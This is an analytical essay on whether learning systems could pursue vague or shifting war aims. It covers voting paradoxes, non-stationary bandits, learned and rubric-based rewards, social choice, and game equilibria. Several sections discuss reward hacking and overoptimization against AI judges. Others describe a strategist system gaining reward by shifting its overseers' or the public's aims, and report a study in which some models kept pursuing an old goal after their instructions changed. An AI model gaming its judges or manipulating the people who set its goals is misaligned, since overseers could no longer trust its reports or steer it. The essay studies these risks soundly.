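Even people who accept the result may disagree about what it means. Winners often claim a mandate, which is the voters' approval for a particular policy. In 1990 the political scientist Robert Dahl called the presidential mandate a myth, because a vote for a candidate doesn't show which of the candidate's policies the voter supports.

The Ostrogorski paradox makes the problem worse. Suppose five voters each choose the party they agree with on most of three issues.

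| Voter | War | Taxes | Immigration | Votes for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | B | A |
| 2 | A | B | A | A |
| 3 | B | A | A | A |
| 4 | B | B | B | B |
| 5 | B | B | B | B |
| Majority | B | B | B | A |

Party A can win an election by three votes to two even though most voters prefer Party B's policy on every issue. The count is correct and nobody has cheated, but it would be false to claim that the voters had endorsed any of A's policies.

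Vance blamed the war with Iran for the Republicans' defeat in the midterms, while Chow credits anger over AI data centres with helping the Democrats. Both may be right about some voters, but ballots don't record why people voted as they did.

The Democrats' majorities also do not let them carry out whatever they believe their voters wanted. The new Congress does not sit until January 2027, and Trump can veto its bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, which means 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. The Democrats won 56 Senate seats and 259 House seats, so they would need Republican votes to end the war by law against the president's wishes.

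## Learning when the objective changes or comes later

The chatbots that learned to persuade had no victory to aim for, but the measure of their success stayed the same throughout. Governments at war often change their goals, or settle on them only after the fighting has begun. Computer scientists have proved a good deal about how well a reward-driven learner can handle goals that change or are set late.

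### What a reward can express

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, the idea that we can treat any goal as maximising the expected total of a single number, called the reward, that the learner receives over time. If so, a win condition is only one of many possible sources of reward.

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what a goal must be like for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a ranking of histories, meaning everything a learner does and observes, and of gambles between histories. The ranking has to satisfy five axioms:

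- Completeness: for any two gambles, it puts one above the other or ranks them equal.
- Transitivity: if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- Independence: if it puts A above B, it still does so when both carry the same chance of turning into C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same event at the start of two histories may shrink the difference in their value, but by a proportion that depends only on that event.

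The first four are the standard axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They guarantee that each outcome can be given a number so that ordering by expected value reproduces the ranking. The fifth lets a designer break that number into step-by-step rewards, called Markov rewards, that depend only on the learner's latest observation and action.

None of the axioms mentions winning, or even an end to the contest. A government that could consistently rank every possible course of a war would have a reward function without ever defining victory. The premise that reward-driven learning needs a fixed win condition is therefore false as worded. The axioms are still hard for a government to satisfy. If its aim is too vague for it to say whether it prefers a ceasefire today to another year of fighting for one more province, its preferences violate completeness.

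Limits on losses can violate independence. Suppose a government wants to take as many towns as possible but rejects any plan with more than 1,000 expected deaths. A bold plan would take ten towns with 2,000 expected deaths, while a cautious one would take four with 1,000, so the government chooses the cautious plan. Now suppose there is an even chance that a ceasefire will stop either plan before it starts. The bold plan's expected deaths fall to 1,000, and the government switches to it, although the ceasefire is equally likely under both plans. With a fixed penalty per death instead of a limit, it would choose the same plan both times. Bowling and colleagues analyse an example with this structure. Engineers can train a system with a reward and a separate limit, but then the reward alone no longer defines the goal.

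Other goals defeat only the simplest rewards. Suppose a government will accept an attack in the north or an attack in the south, but not both and not neither. Let *N* and *S* be the rewards for what happens on each front. If both acceptable plans score 10, then

[*N*(attack) + *S*(hold)] + [*N*(hold) + *S*(attack)] = 20.

The scores of the two unacceptable plans use the same four numbers, so they also add up to 20, and at least one of those plans must score 10 or more. No choice of numbers can therefore rank both acceptable plans above both unacceptable ones. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves an abstract version of this result and gives the example of always moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is.

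The remedy is to let the reward in the south depend on what the army did in the north. A reward that depends on the whole history can express more goals, but the learner will rarely meet the same history twice, so it needs far more experience. Abel and colleagues also prove that a designer may be able to write a suitable reward for each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. Before writing a reward for a war, the designer might have to know what kind of enemy the system will face.

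### Aims that keep moving

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticises the field for treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as adaptation. There is still a substantial theory of learning from changing rewards. Much of it starts with the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines and sees only the payout of the chosen one. For a government at war, each machine would be a policy, and its payout would be how well that policy serves the current aim.

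The dynamic regret is how much the gambler loses, in total, compared with someone who always knows which machine is currently best:

regret = Σ (expected payout of the best machine now − expected payout of the chosen machine).

The variation budget, *V*, is the most that the payouts can change in total over all *T* rounds. The change in each round is the largest change in any one machine's expected payout. The payouts can drift slowly or jump, as long as the total change stays within *V*.

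With *K* machines and payouts between 0 and 1, Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, proved that the smallest regret anyone can guarantee grows as

(*KV*)^(1/3) · *T*^(2/3),

apart from constants and a small factor that depends on *K*. If we ignore *K* too, the average loss per round is about (*V*/*T*)^(1/3), so it depends only on how much change there is per round.

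| Rounds (*T*) | Total change (*V*) | Average loss per round | Rounds before starting afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.22 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 0.46 | 5 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 10,000 |

The last column comes from the method that achieves this rate, which periodically discards what it has learned and starts again. When *V* is 1,000, it restarts every round, so it learns nothing useful. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since a gambler who picked between two machines at random would lose at most 0.5 a round. The proof only covers values of *V* up to *T*/*K*, which is 500 for two machines, so the row for 1,000 is a limiting case.

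The first row shows where the rate comes from. Suppose the 1,000 rounds are split into ten stretches of 100, and in each stretch one randomly chosen machine is better than the others by 0.1. These ten changes of 0.1 use up the budget of 1. Averaging 100 noisy payouts leaves an error of about 0.1 (one over the square root of 100), so the gambler can barely identify the better machine before the next stretch begins. Keeping more old results reduces the noise but mixes in payouts from when another machine was best.

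This limit applies to any person or computer that learns only from past payouts. An easier standard is to do nearly as well as the best single slot machine in hindsight. A gambler can meet this standard even when an opponent sets the payouts, with an average loss of around 0.03 after 1,000 rounds. But if a government alternates between wanting to capture a city and wanting to spare it, even the best single policy will be wrong half the time.

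In full reinforcement learning, actions also affect which situation comes next. *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge* (Wei and Luo, 2021) presents a method that achieves the same rate on many such problems without requiring *V* in advance. The method runs copies of a standard learning algorithm over short and long periods, and the short runs quickly reveal large changes. If the environment has *L* stable periods, the regret grows no faster than √(*LT*). With one abrupt change in 1,000 rounds, *L* is 2 and the total regret is about 45, or less than 0.05 a round. These formulas leave out multipliers that grow with the number of possible situations, which would be enormous in a war.

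*Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2020) sets separate variation budgets, or limits on total change, for rewards and the environment. A new political purpose would count against the reward budget, and a new weapon against the environment budget. *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that transformers, the type of network behind language models, can also achieve the best possible rate of dynamic regret.

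The theory therefore allows learning under moderate change, but it assumes a great many scored rounds. If a government gets ten clear readings of its progress during a war, and the total change is 1, the formula gives an average loss of almost half a point. The gambler also has to infer every change from the payouts, whereas a government can tell its armed forces what it now wants.

### Learning the world before the objective

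A system can start learning before someone states the objective. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) divides the work into two phases. In the first, the learner receives no reward. It finds ways to reach every situation it has a reasonable chance of reaching, tries actions there, and estimates what each action leads to. In the second, somebody supplies a reward and the learner calculates a nearly optimal plan from those estimates. The same data work for any number of rewards, including ones people choose after seeing the earlier plans.

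In a world with 1,000 situations, preparing for every possible reward takes roughly 1,000 times as many trial runs as learning for a reward known in advance. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) shows that this difference disappears in worlds where rewards and the effects of actions both depend linearly on a known list of features.

Jin and colleagues assume a finite, unchanging world that the learner can restart repeatedly. They also let the learner ignore situations it could hardly ever reach. That is safe in their model because rewards lie between 0 and 1, so a one-in-a-million event barely affects the average. But if the scale has to include a nuclear war that is 1,000 times as bad as losing a province, losing the province counts for only 0.001. Since the number of runs grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, getting decisions about provinces right would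 then take about a million times as many runs. The learner would also have to explore the situations that lead to nuclear war, which it can do only in a simulator.

Another approach is to train on many goals and choose one later. A goal-conditioned policy, π(*a*|*s*, *g*), chooses an action *a* based on both the situation *s* and the goal *g*. Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) used a related method in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* to build Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. A user can ask it to copy a movement, reach a pose or maximise a new reward without further training for the task. *BFM-Zero* (2025) does the same for a humanoid with 29 joints.

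### Weighing casualties against territory

Many changes of aim only alter how much one thing matters compared with another. A system can prepare for these by learning what each plan would lead to and leaving the weights blank. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) describes the standard technique, successor features, which are the totals of each relevant quantity that the learner expects if it follows a given policy. The value of a policy is then

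value = *w*₁ · *ψ*₁ + *w*₂ · *ψ*₂ + …,

where each *ψ* is an expected total and each *w* is the weight that someone gives it.

Suppose a system has learned the expected results of four plans. A government scores each plan as districts gained minus *c* times casualties in thousands.

| Plan | Districts | Casualties | Score if *c* = 0.5 | Score if *c* = 1 | Score if *c* = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
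| Assault | 10 | 6,000 | 7 | 4 | −20 |
| Siege | 7 | 2,000 | 6 | 5 | −3 |
| Raid | 4 | 1,500 | 3.25 | 2.5 | −3.5 |
| Hold | 0 | 500 | −0.25 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

Multi-objective learning builds a set of plans, each of which is best for some balance of aims. For example, as casualties come to matter more, the best plan changes from assault to siege to holding the line, and the system can switch plans without new experience. Goodman and colleagues suggested this method for wargames as an alternative to fixing the victory points beforehand.

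Such a set can help even if the government never settles on a weight. If it knows only that *c* lies between 0.5 and 5, it can choose the siege, which never scores more than one point below the best plan for any *c* in that range.

No value of the weight *c* makes the raid the best plan, but a government that refuses to risk more than 1,500 casualties would choose it over holding the line. A system that kept only the plans that are best for some value of *c* would have discarded the raid.

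The system must also have learned about whatever the new aim involves. Behavioural foundation models, such as Meta Motivo, learn their own features instead of relying on a designer's list. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that when a reward arrives, the model finds the combination of features that fits it best and uses the policy it has already trained for that combination. According to *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026), this policy is guaranteed to be optimal only if the features can reproduce the reward exactly. A system that had learned only about Iranian missiles and American casualties could not have planned for reopening the Strait of Hormuz, however those features were weighted.

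### Language models with a new goal midway

Users can tell a language model its new objective in words. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys agents that adapt without retraining by using the record of what has happened so far. When the goal changes, parts of that record become misleading, though they may become useful again if the old goal returns. One open problem the survey lists is developing a theory of how agents should handle stale or conflicting evidence.

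Experiments show that models can often follow a changed goal, but not reliably. In *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025), simulated customers changed their requests partway through a conversation. A model counted as recovering from a change if it acknowledged the new request and didn't hand the customer to a human. On a set of new airline tasks, GPT-4o recovered from 92.2% of the changes and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 48.6%. GPT-4o's score for completing those tasks was lower, at about 60%.

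In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted models in the middle of tasks on websites. When a user added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed 55% of the tasks, compared with 13% when it never received the addition. The model used the new information, but the comparison doesn't show how many of its failures the change caused.

In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), models managed an investment portfolio for profit until the researchers rewrote the models' instructions after 15 steps, making the goal to minimise emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched reliably. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit, though a version of Sonnet that reasons before answering did switch. In a related test, models took over from a weaker model after the goal had changed from emissions to profit. Most put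 new money into profitable stocks but failed to sell the old environmental ones.

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the failure rates are probably out of date. The experiments still show that a trained system can take on an objective it wasn't given in training. But the goals in the experiments were clear and easy to check, so they tested whether models can follow a new aim, which is much easier than deciding what a government should want.

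A system rewarded for meeting whatever aim the government currently holds could also raise its reward by persuading the government to adopt an easier aim or declare victory early. Trainers would have to prevent it from gaining reward this way while still letting it give honest advice that an aim is unachievable.

### Which assumptions war breaks

| Method or result | What it assumes | How war can differ |
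|---|---|---|
| Reward hypothesis | Someone can consistently rank whole histories | Governments leave hard comparisons unsettled |
| Regret bounds | Many scored rounds and limited change | Few clear readings, and aims that jump |
| Reward-free exploration | A finite, stable world and repeated runs | Nobody can restart a war, and the enemy adapts |
| Successor features | The new aim weighs things the system has learned about | Fighting creates new stakes |

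All four also need someone to eventually state or observe a reward. With deterrence, there may never be an observation that shows whether a policy worked.

The assumption of a stable world is the hardest to defend. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines behavioural foundation models for a fixed environment, but much of a strategist's environment is the enemy. A government that changes its own aim changes its reward, but when the enemy's aim changes, so does the enemy's behaviour. The same actions then lead to different results, and what the system has learned about the world goes out of date. This can also happen when a government lowers its own demands, since the enemy may then resist less, as Clausewitz expected. Training against many simulated rivals, as for deterrence, helps only if the real enemy resembles one of them.

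The strong reading of the argument is wrong about changing aims. A learner can follow an aim that moves slowly or jumps only a few times, and it can switch at once to a stated aim that it has prepared for. Unlimited and unannounced change does prevent learning in principle, but it does so for human strategists too. The weak reading still holds, because present methods learn from repeated runs in a world that stays much the same, and war offers little repetition or stability.

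How a system can handle a vague aim depends on how precisely the government eventually defines it. If the government settles on a precise definition later, the system can prepare for many possible definitions in the meantime. If the government only narrows the range, as with the weight on casualties, the system can look for a plan that does well across that range. If the government never ranks the outcomes, the system has no reward to learn from, and the strong reading holds. But then nobody could show that a human strategist had served the aim better than a machine, because the government never decided what "better" would mean.

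## Learning an objective from people who disagree

A government that cannot rank every possible outcome of a war may still know which of two peace plans it prefers. Engineers can turn many such choices into a learned reward, a score from a model trained on human judgements rather than from a fixed rule. This lets them train a system to pursue a vague aim. The reward also combines the views of people who disagree, though not always in a way they would accept.

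### From comparisons to a reward

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code but easy to recognise. People watched pairs of short clips and picked the better one, and the robot learned the backflip from about 900 of these choices.

AI companies train chatbots in much the same way. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) describes the process in three steps. People compare the chatbot's answers. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly.

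The reward model usually assumes that people choose answer *a* over answer *b* with probability

1 / (1 + *e*^(*u*(*b*) − *u*(*a*))),

where *u* is the score. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of two means 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

People don't have to define a good answer, but they do have to recognise one. They can see a backflip in a video clip, but with war plans they can only judge which of two looks more promising.

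### Checklists and AI judges

Human comparisons are slow and expensive, so developers increasingly use language models as judges. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a strong model wrote a rubric for each medical or scientific question, a checklist of 7 to 20 weighted criteria. A judge model then decided which criteria an answer met. In the simplest version the reward is

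(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria).

Suppose a rubric scores peace plans on whether they state what the enemy must do (weight 1), explain how compliance will be checked (0.7), and estimate the cost (0.3). A plan that meets the first and third criteria but not the second scores 1.3/2, or 0.65.

In the best version, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave one overall mark. On HealthBench, a medical test that uses criteria written by physicians, a model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge's marks without a checklist. Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" worked less well.

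The rubrics also depended on good reference answers. In a separate comparison, the trained model scored 35.9% when the rubric-writing model was given a reference answer and 32.0% when it was not. Medicine has reference answers because doctors often know the right advice, but nobody has a reference answer for how to end the war with Iran.

Developers already use such judges for professional work. *Thomson* (2026) describes training a model for tasks such as drafting and transactional work, where no program can fully define a correct answer. The developers checked whether differences in the judge's scores matched differences in quality that experts saw.

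### Three factions and one reward

Suppose three factions in a government disagree about what a war is for.

| Share | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Regime change | Disarmament | Withdrawal |
| 35% | Disarmament | Withdrawal | Regime change |
| 25% | Withdrawal | Regime change | Disarmament |

Of the government's members, 65% prefer regime change to disarmament, 75% prefer disarmament to withdrawal, and 60% prefer withdrawal to regime change. These majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever aim the government adopts, most of its members would prefer another.

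A reward model still produces a ranking. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, with enough comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, the standard method ranks options by their average share of support against each alternative, which is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count. Regime change averages 52.5% (65% against disarmament and 40% against withdrawal), disarmament 55% and withdrawal 42.5%. The trained system would therefore pursue disarmament, although nearly two-thirds of the government prefers regime change to it. If the factions were equal in size, every option would average 50%, and chance variation in the data would decide which one the system pursued.

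Adding a near-duplicate option can also change the result, even if no one changes their mind. Suppose planners offer two versions of disarmament, with different inspectors, and people are evenly split between them. Regime change now averages 57% and each version of disarmament 53%, so regime change wins. Conitzer and colleagues warn that near-duplicates may be common among a chatbot's possible answers.

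Factions can also exploit the method. With the original three options, regime change would come first if members making up 15 of the first faction's 40 percentage points falsely ranked disarmament last.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about grants for poor students, so the chatbot learns not to mention the grants, although the few users who need the information need it badly. The researchers prove that no method can always recover people's average benefit from comparisons alone.

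A different voting rule would not remove the problem. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options in which three well-known rules each pick a different winner. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any method of combining rankings that meets a short list of reasonable conditions makes one person a dictator.

Engineers can at least make the disagreement visible. The standard reward model is trained without a record of who made each choice, so it can't distinguish a split between two determined camps from one person's indecision. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that gives each option a range of scores that is wider when people disagree about it. Conitzer and colleagues suggest having a group rank the same answers and combining the rankings by a stated rule before training. They also consider building separate systems for groups that disagree, but that wouldn't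 settle a dispute over war aims, because a government can't withdraw from a war and overthrow the enemy at the same time.

A system can still learn an objective from people who disagree, but someone has to choose a rule for combining their preferences. That choice is political, and engineers may make it without noticing. Governments already have rules of this kind, such as a president's authority or a cabinet vote, and a system could learn from the decisions they produce. But the losing factions would still deny that the system was serving the right aim.

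### Staying unsure about the goal

A system trained in any of these ways usually ends up treating one reward as correct. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, the system instead treats the reward its designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted. In one of their examples, a robot must cross grass and dirt to reach a target, and the written reward doesn't cover lava because the designer never thought about it. Many goals would have led the designer to write the same reward, including some in which lava is terrible, so a cautious robot goes around it. Similarly, a system told in February 2026 to destroy Iran's missiles could have treated the failure to mention the Strait of Hormuz as an oversight, and checked before recommending anything that might close it.

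In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, a person and a machine receive the same payoff but only the person knows what it is, so the machine can benefit from checking before it acts. Suppose the machine puts an 80% chance on the government valuing a strike at 10 and a 20% chance on its valuing the strike at −20. Striking at once has an average payoff of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the machine asks first and the government forbids a strike it doesn't want, the average payoff is 8, so asking is worthwhile unless the delay would reduce the payoff by more than 4. If the machine were 99% sure that the government valued the strike at 10, asking would gain only 0.2.

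This helps with aims that the designer left vague or incomplete. It helps less with disputed aims, because somebody still has to decide which faction answers the question. The basic model also assumes that the person has a fixed goal. If the government hasn't settled on a goal, the way the machine asks may influence which one it chooses.

### Aims the strategist can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models situations in which an action can change both the world and the way a person judges it. In one example, Bob hates conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 the first time, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps.

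A more general version can be proved for a class of simple cases. If a person would give higher ratings on average after being changed, a system that plans far enough ahead has an incentive to change them. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but not all, since clickbait gets clicks at once and loses the reader's trust only later.

The system could instead score its actions by some other version of the person's views. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, five of which show the range of problems:

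| Whose views count | Problem |
|---|---|
| The person's views at each moment | Rewards making the person easier to please |
| The person's final views | Ignores every earlier objection to being changed |
| The person's initial views | Can entrench them, even if the person would have reconsidered |
| The views the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping the person reach better ones |
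| Every view the person could come to hold, all of which must prefer the plan to doing nothing | May permit nothing except doing nothing |

All eight either invite unwanted influence or are too cautious to be useful.

The problem is especially serious for a strategist because it works over long periods and has access to the people who set its aims. It could change those aims without lying to anyone. Suppose a public dislikes the first month of a war but wants revenge once its soldiers have died. A system rewarded by the public's current approval could gain from starting the war, because the deaths would make people approve of the later fighting.

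Banning all influence would also rule out useful warnings. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same numbers can describe a change people would welcome and one they would resent, so the mathematics alone may not be enough to distinguish honest advice from manipulation. Trainers could ask people who never talk to the system to judge its work, but a system that shapes a war also affects those people's views.

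### Pushing a learned reward too far

Even if nobody's aims change, a learned reward is only an estimate of what people want, so Goodhart's law applies to it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used one reward model as a stand-in for people, trained other reward models on its choices, and optimised against those. The true score, which came from the stand-in, rose and then fell. When they simply picked the highest-scoring of many answers, it followed

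*d*(α − β*d*),

where *d* measures how far the choice has moved from the original model's usual answers, and α and β are constants. If α is 1 and β is 0.1, the true score peaks at 2.5 when *d* is 5 and is back to zero when *d* is 10.

Checklists have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on checklist scores from a weaker AI judge and regularly had a stronger judge mark the same answers. On medical questions, the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's peaked at 31.2% and then fell. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Ignoring a random 30–50% of the criteria at each training step made the checklist harder to exploit, but the stronger judge's score on science still fell by at least 16 points.

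*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) examined the criteria that a model had newly learned to satisfy, according to the judge used to train it. When that judge was weak, the share of these criteria that three stronger judges all found unmet rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. When the training judge was strong, the share stayed between 15% and 28%.

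Judges using the checklist preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the model from before training. The trained answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise, because the checklists mostly rewarded answers for what they included. A checklist for war plans could easily have the same flaw, since checking that a plan discusses the enemy's response is easier than checking that it predicts the response correctly.

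Some errors in a judge's scores do little harm. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a score as true quality plus bias plus random noise. Noise tends to average out over many answers, but training can reinforce a bias. The averaging may explain why *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) concludes that training is robust to erroneous rewards. However, a judge that consistently scores bold plans slightly too high would train a system to favor bold plans.

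### Refereeing a game with no right answer

Wargamers have faced this problem for two centuries. In a wargame, a referee decides what each move achieved, which is called adjudication. Prussian officers in the 1820s used tables and dice for this. By the 1870s many referees relied on their own judgement instead, because the rules were too slow. Both methods are still used. Stephen Downes-Martin, a wargaming specialist, calls the adjudicator the dominant player, because the adjudicator controls the world that everyone else sees. A system trained in such a game would therefore learn the referee's view of how war works.

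Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, tested how much the method of adjudication matters. The material was 378 player actions from nine games of an exercise about AI agents breaking into a company's servers. Players followed a script and stated each action's chance of success. The adjudicator turned this into a target number, and the action succeeded if the roll of a 20-sided die, plus or minus an adjustment, reached the target. Epstein kept every roll the same and compared four methods:

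- a rulebook that set the numbers by formula
- an AI judge that could adjust the rulebook's numbers
- an AI judge that set the numbers without a rulebook
- a panel of four AI judges without a rulebook, with the median deciding

In one case a player claimed a 60% chance and the die showed 10. The rulebook set a target of 9 and added 2 to the roll, so the action succeeded. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judging freely, set a target of 12 and added nothing, so the action failed.

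Epstein then had two judges rule on the same actions again. The table shows how often the outcome changed.

| Judge | Adjusting the rulebook | Without a rulebook |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Switching from one judge to the other changed outcomes only about three percentage points more often than re-running the same judge did, and nine games are too few to confirm that difference.

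The panel reversed 40 of the rulebook's outcomes, but many of the reversals cancelled out, so the number of successes rose only from 271 to 279. One of the exercise's published findings depended on 15 rulings, and it changed under four of the six AI adjudicators and in every re-run. Another depended on 190 rulings and held in all nine games on every adjudicator's first run, though one re-run changed it in a single game. The panel members' responses never expressed uncertainty, and the panel's rulings were about as likely to differ from the rulebook's when its members roughly agreed as when they were far apart.

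Epstein, who runs a company that designs wargames, stresses that consistent rulings are not necessarily correct. The exercise had no right answers, and no human panel ruled on the same actions. A judge tied to a rulebook was bound to vary less, but the rulebook may be wrong. Under this rulebook, a player who claims better odds gets an easier target, so a system trained under it would learn to claim near-certainty every time. That would be worse for training than an inconsistent judge, because many repetitions would average out random variation in the rulings. If a judge has a usual ruling on each action and departs from it at random, a 15.9% reversal rate means it departs about 9% of the time.

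### Do judged rewards carry over?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, believe there is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if success is easy to check, as when a program has to pass tests. As evidence that AI agents can't yet do open-ended research, they report that expert reviewers clearly rejected papers the agents had written. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, similarly finds that a research agent's reward can be harder to verify than its task.

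The distinction is blurry. A program can check whether a search tool's answer matches the expected words, but *What Broke & Why* (2026) warns that a system can still exploit such a check, because the check isn't the real goal.

Training on judged rewards can also improve performance on tests that no judge marks. In Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, a model trained with science checklists scored up to 7% higher, in relative terms, on a multiple-choice science exam than one trained on a judge's marks alone. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reviews work in which combining checkable rewards with checklists beat using either alone. The models that learned persuasion from a reward model also shifted people's opinions further.

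The gap could be widening despite these gains on open-ended tasks if performance on checkable tasks is improving faster. But the rejected papers only show how research agents performed at one time, so they don't establish that the gap is growing. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which would provide better evidence.

The successes are less encouraging for strategy because each had an independent check at the end, such as an exam key or a survey of the people who had talked to the AI. A system trained on a learned reward can do better work than its judges could, as the backflip showed, provided they can recognise the improvement. If experts can't tell a brilliant war plan from one that only looks brilliant, training on their judgement won't teach a system to prefer the brilliant one.

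## Strategic settings with several equilibria and no single best strategy

Suppose two governments have each put a number on every possible outcome of their dispute, and each knows the other's numbers. A learning system then has an undisputed reward to maximize. It may still have no best strategy, because its best move depends on what the other side does, and the other side faces the same problem.

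Game theorists therefore look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and moves has at least one, if players may choose at random. Many games have several equilibria.

### Why self-play has a target in two-player games

Suppose an attacker can go through a northern or a southern pass, and the defender can guard only one. Getting through is worth 4 to the attacker in the north and 2 in the south, and meeting the defender is worth nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, so the game is zero-sum. If the attacker goes north with probability 1/3, it averages 4/3 whichever pass the defender guards. If the defender guards the north with probability 2/3, the attacker averages 4/3 whichever pass it chooses.

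John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a number like this 4/3, called its value. If *x* and *y* are the two players' strategies and *E*(*x*, *y*) is the first player's average gain, his minimax theorem states that

max over *x* of [min over *y* of *E*(*x*, *y*)] = min over *y* of [max over *x* of *E*(*x*, *y*)].

The left side is the highest payoff the first player can guarantee itself, and the right side is the lowest payoff the second player can hold it to. A player with several optimal strategies can use any of them, because each guarantees the value.

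This gives self-play a clear target, because in a balanced game a program that reaches an optimal strategy will not lose on average to any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play could in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough computing power and memory.

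An unbeatable strategy may not win as much as possible. The optimal strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, which breaks even on average against everyone, including an opponent who always plays rock. Shoham, Powers and Grenager (2006) observe in *If multi-agent learning is the answer, what is the question?* that the winners of rock-paper-scissors tournaments never play this way.

### A game of chicken

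Two countries claim the same territory, and each must decide whether to mobilise without seeing the other's choice. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (2005), a background paper for that year's Nobel prize in economics, uses this example of a game of chicken. With invented numbers, and A's payoff first, it looks like this:

| | B mobilises | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
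| A mobilises | −20, −20 (war) | 10, 0 |
| A refrains | 0, 10 | 5, 5 |

A does better to mobilise if it expects B to refrain (getting 10 instead of 5), and to refrain if it expects B to mobilise (getting 0 instead of −20). The same is true of B, so the game has two equilibria without randomness, and in each of them exactly one country mobilises. Each country prefers the equilibrium in which it mobilises, but if both mobilise for that reason, each loses 20.

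Choosing the safest strategy doesn't solve the problem either. A can guarantee itself at least 0 only by refraining. In a zero-sum game, if each side chooses the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff, the two strategies form an equilibrium. In this game, both countries would refrain, but each would then do better by mobilising while the other refrains.

There is also an equilibrium in which each country mobilises with probability *p*. It requires both choices to be equally good:

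10(1 − *p*) − 20*p* = 5(1 − *p*),

so *p* is 0.2. War then breaks out 4% of the time, and each side averages 4, which is less than the 5 it would get if both refrained.

Two programs trained against each other on this game might settle on A mobilising, while a second pair, trained separately, settles on B mobilising. Each program has learned the best reply to its training partner. But if the first pair's A meets the second pair's B, both mobilise and they go to war. More of the same training would not help, since neither program was making a mistake in the games it practised.

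### Repetition adds more equilibria

Rivals usually meet more than once, which makes peace easier to sustain. Suppose both countries refrain every year, knowing that if one ever mobilises, the other will mobilise every year afterwards and the offender will have to refrain. A country that breaks the peace gets 10 that year and nothing afterwards, while one that keeps it gets 5 every year. If each year counts δ times as much as the year before, keeping the peace is worth 5/(1 − δ), which is at least 10 when δ is at least one half.

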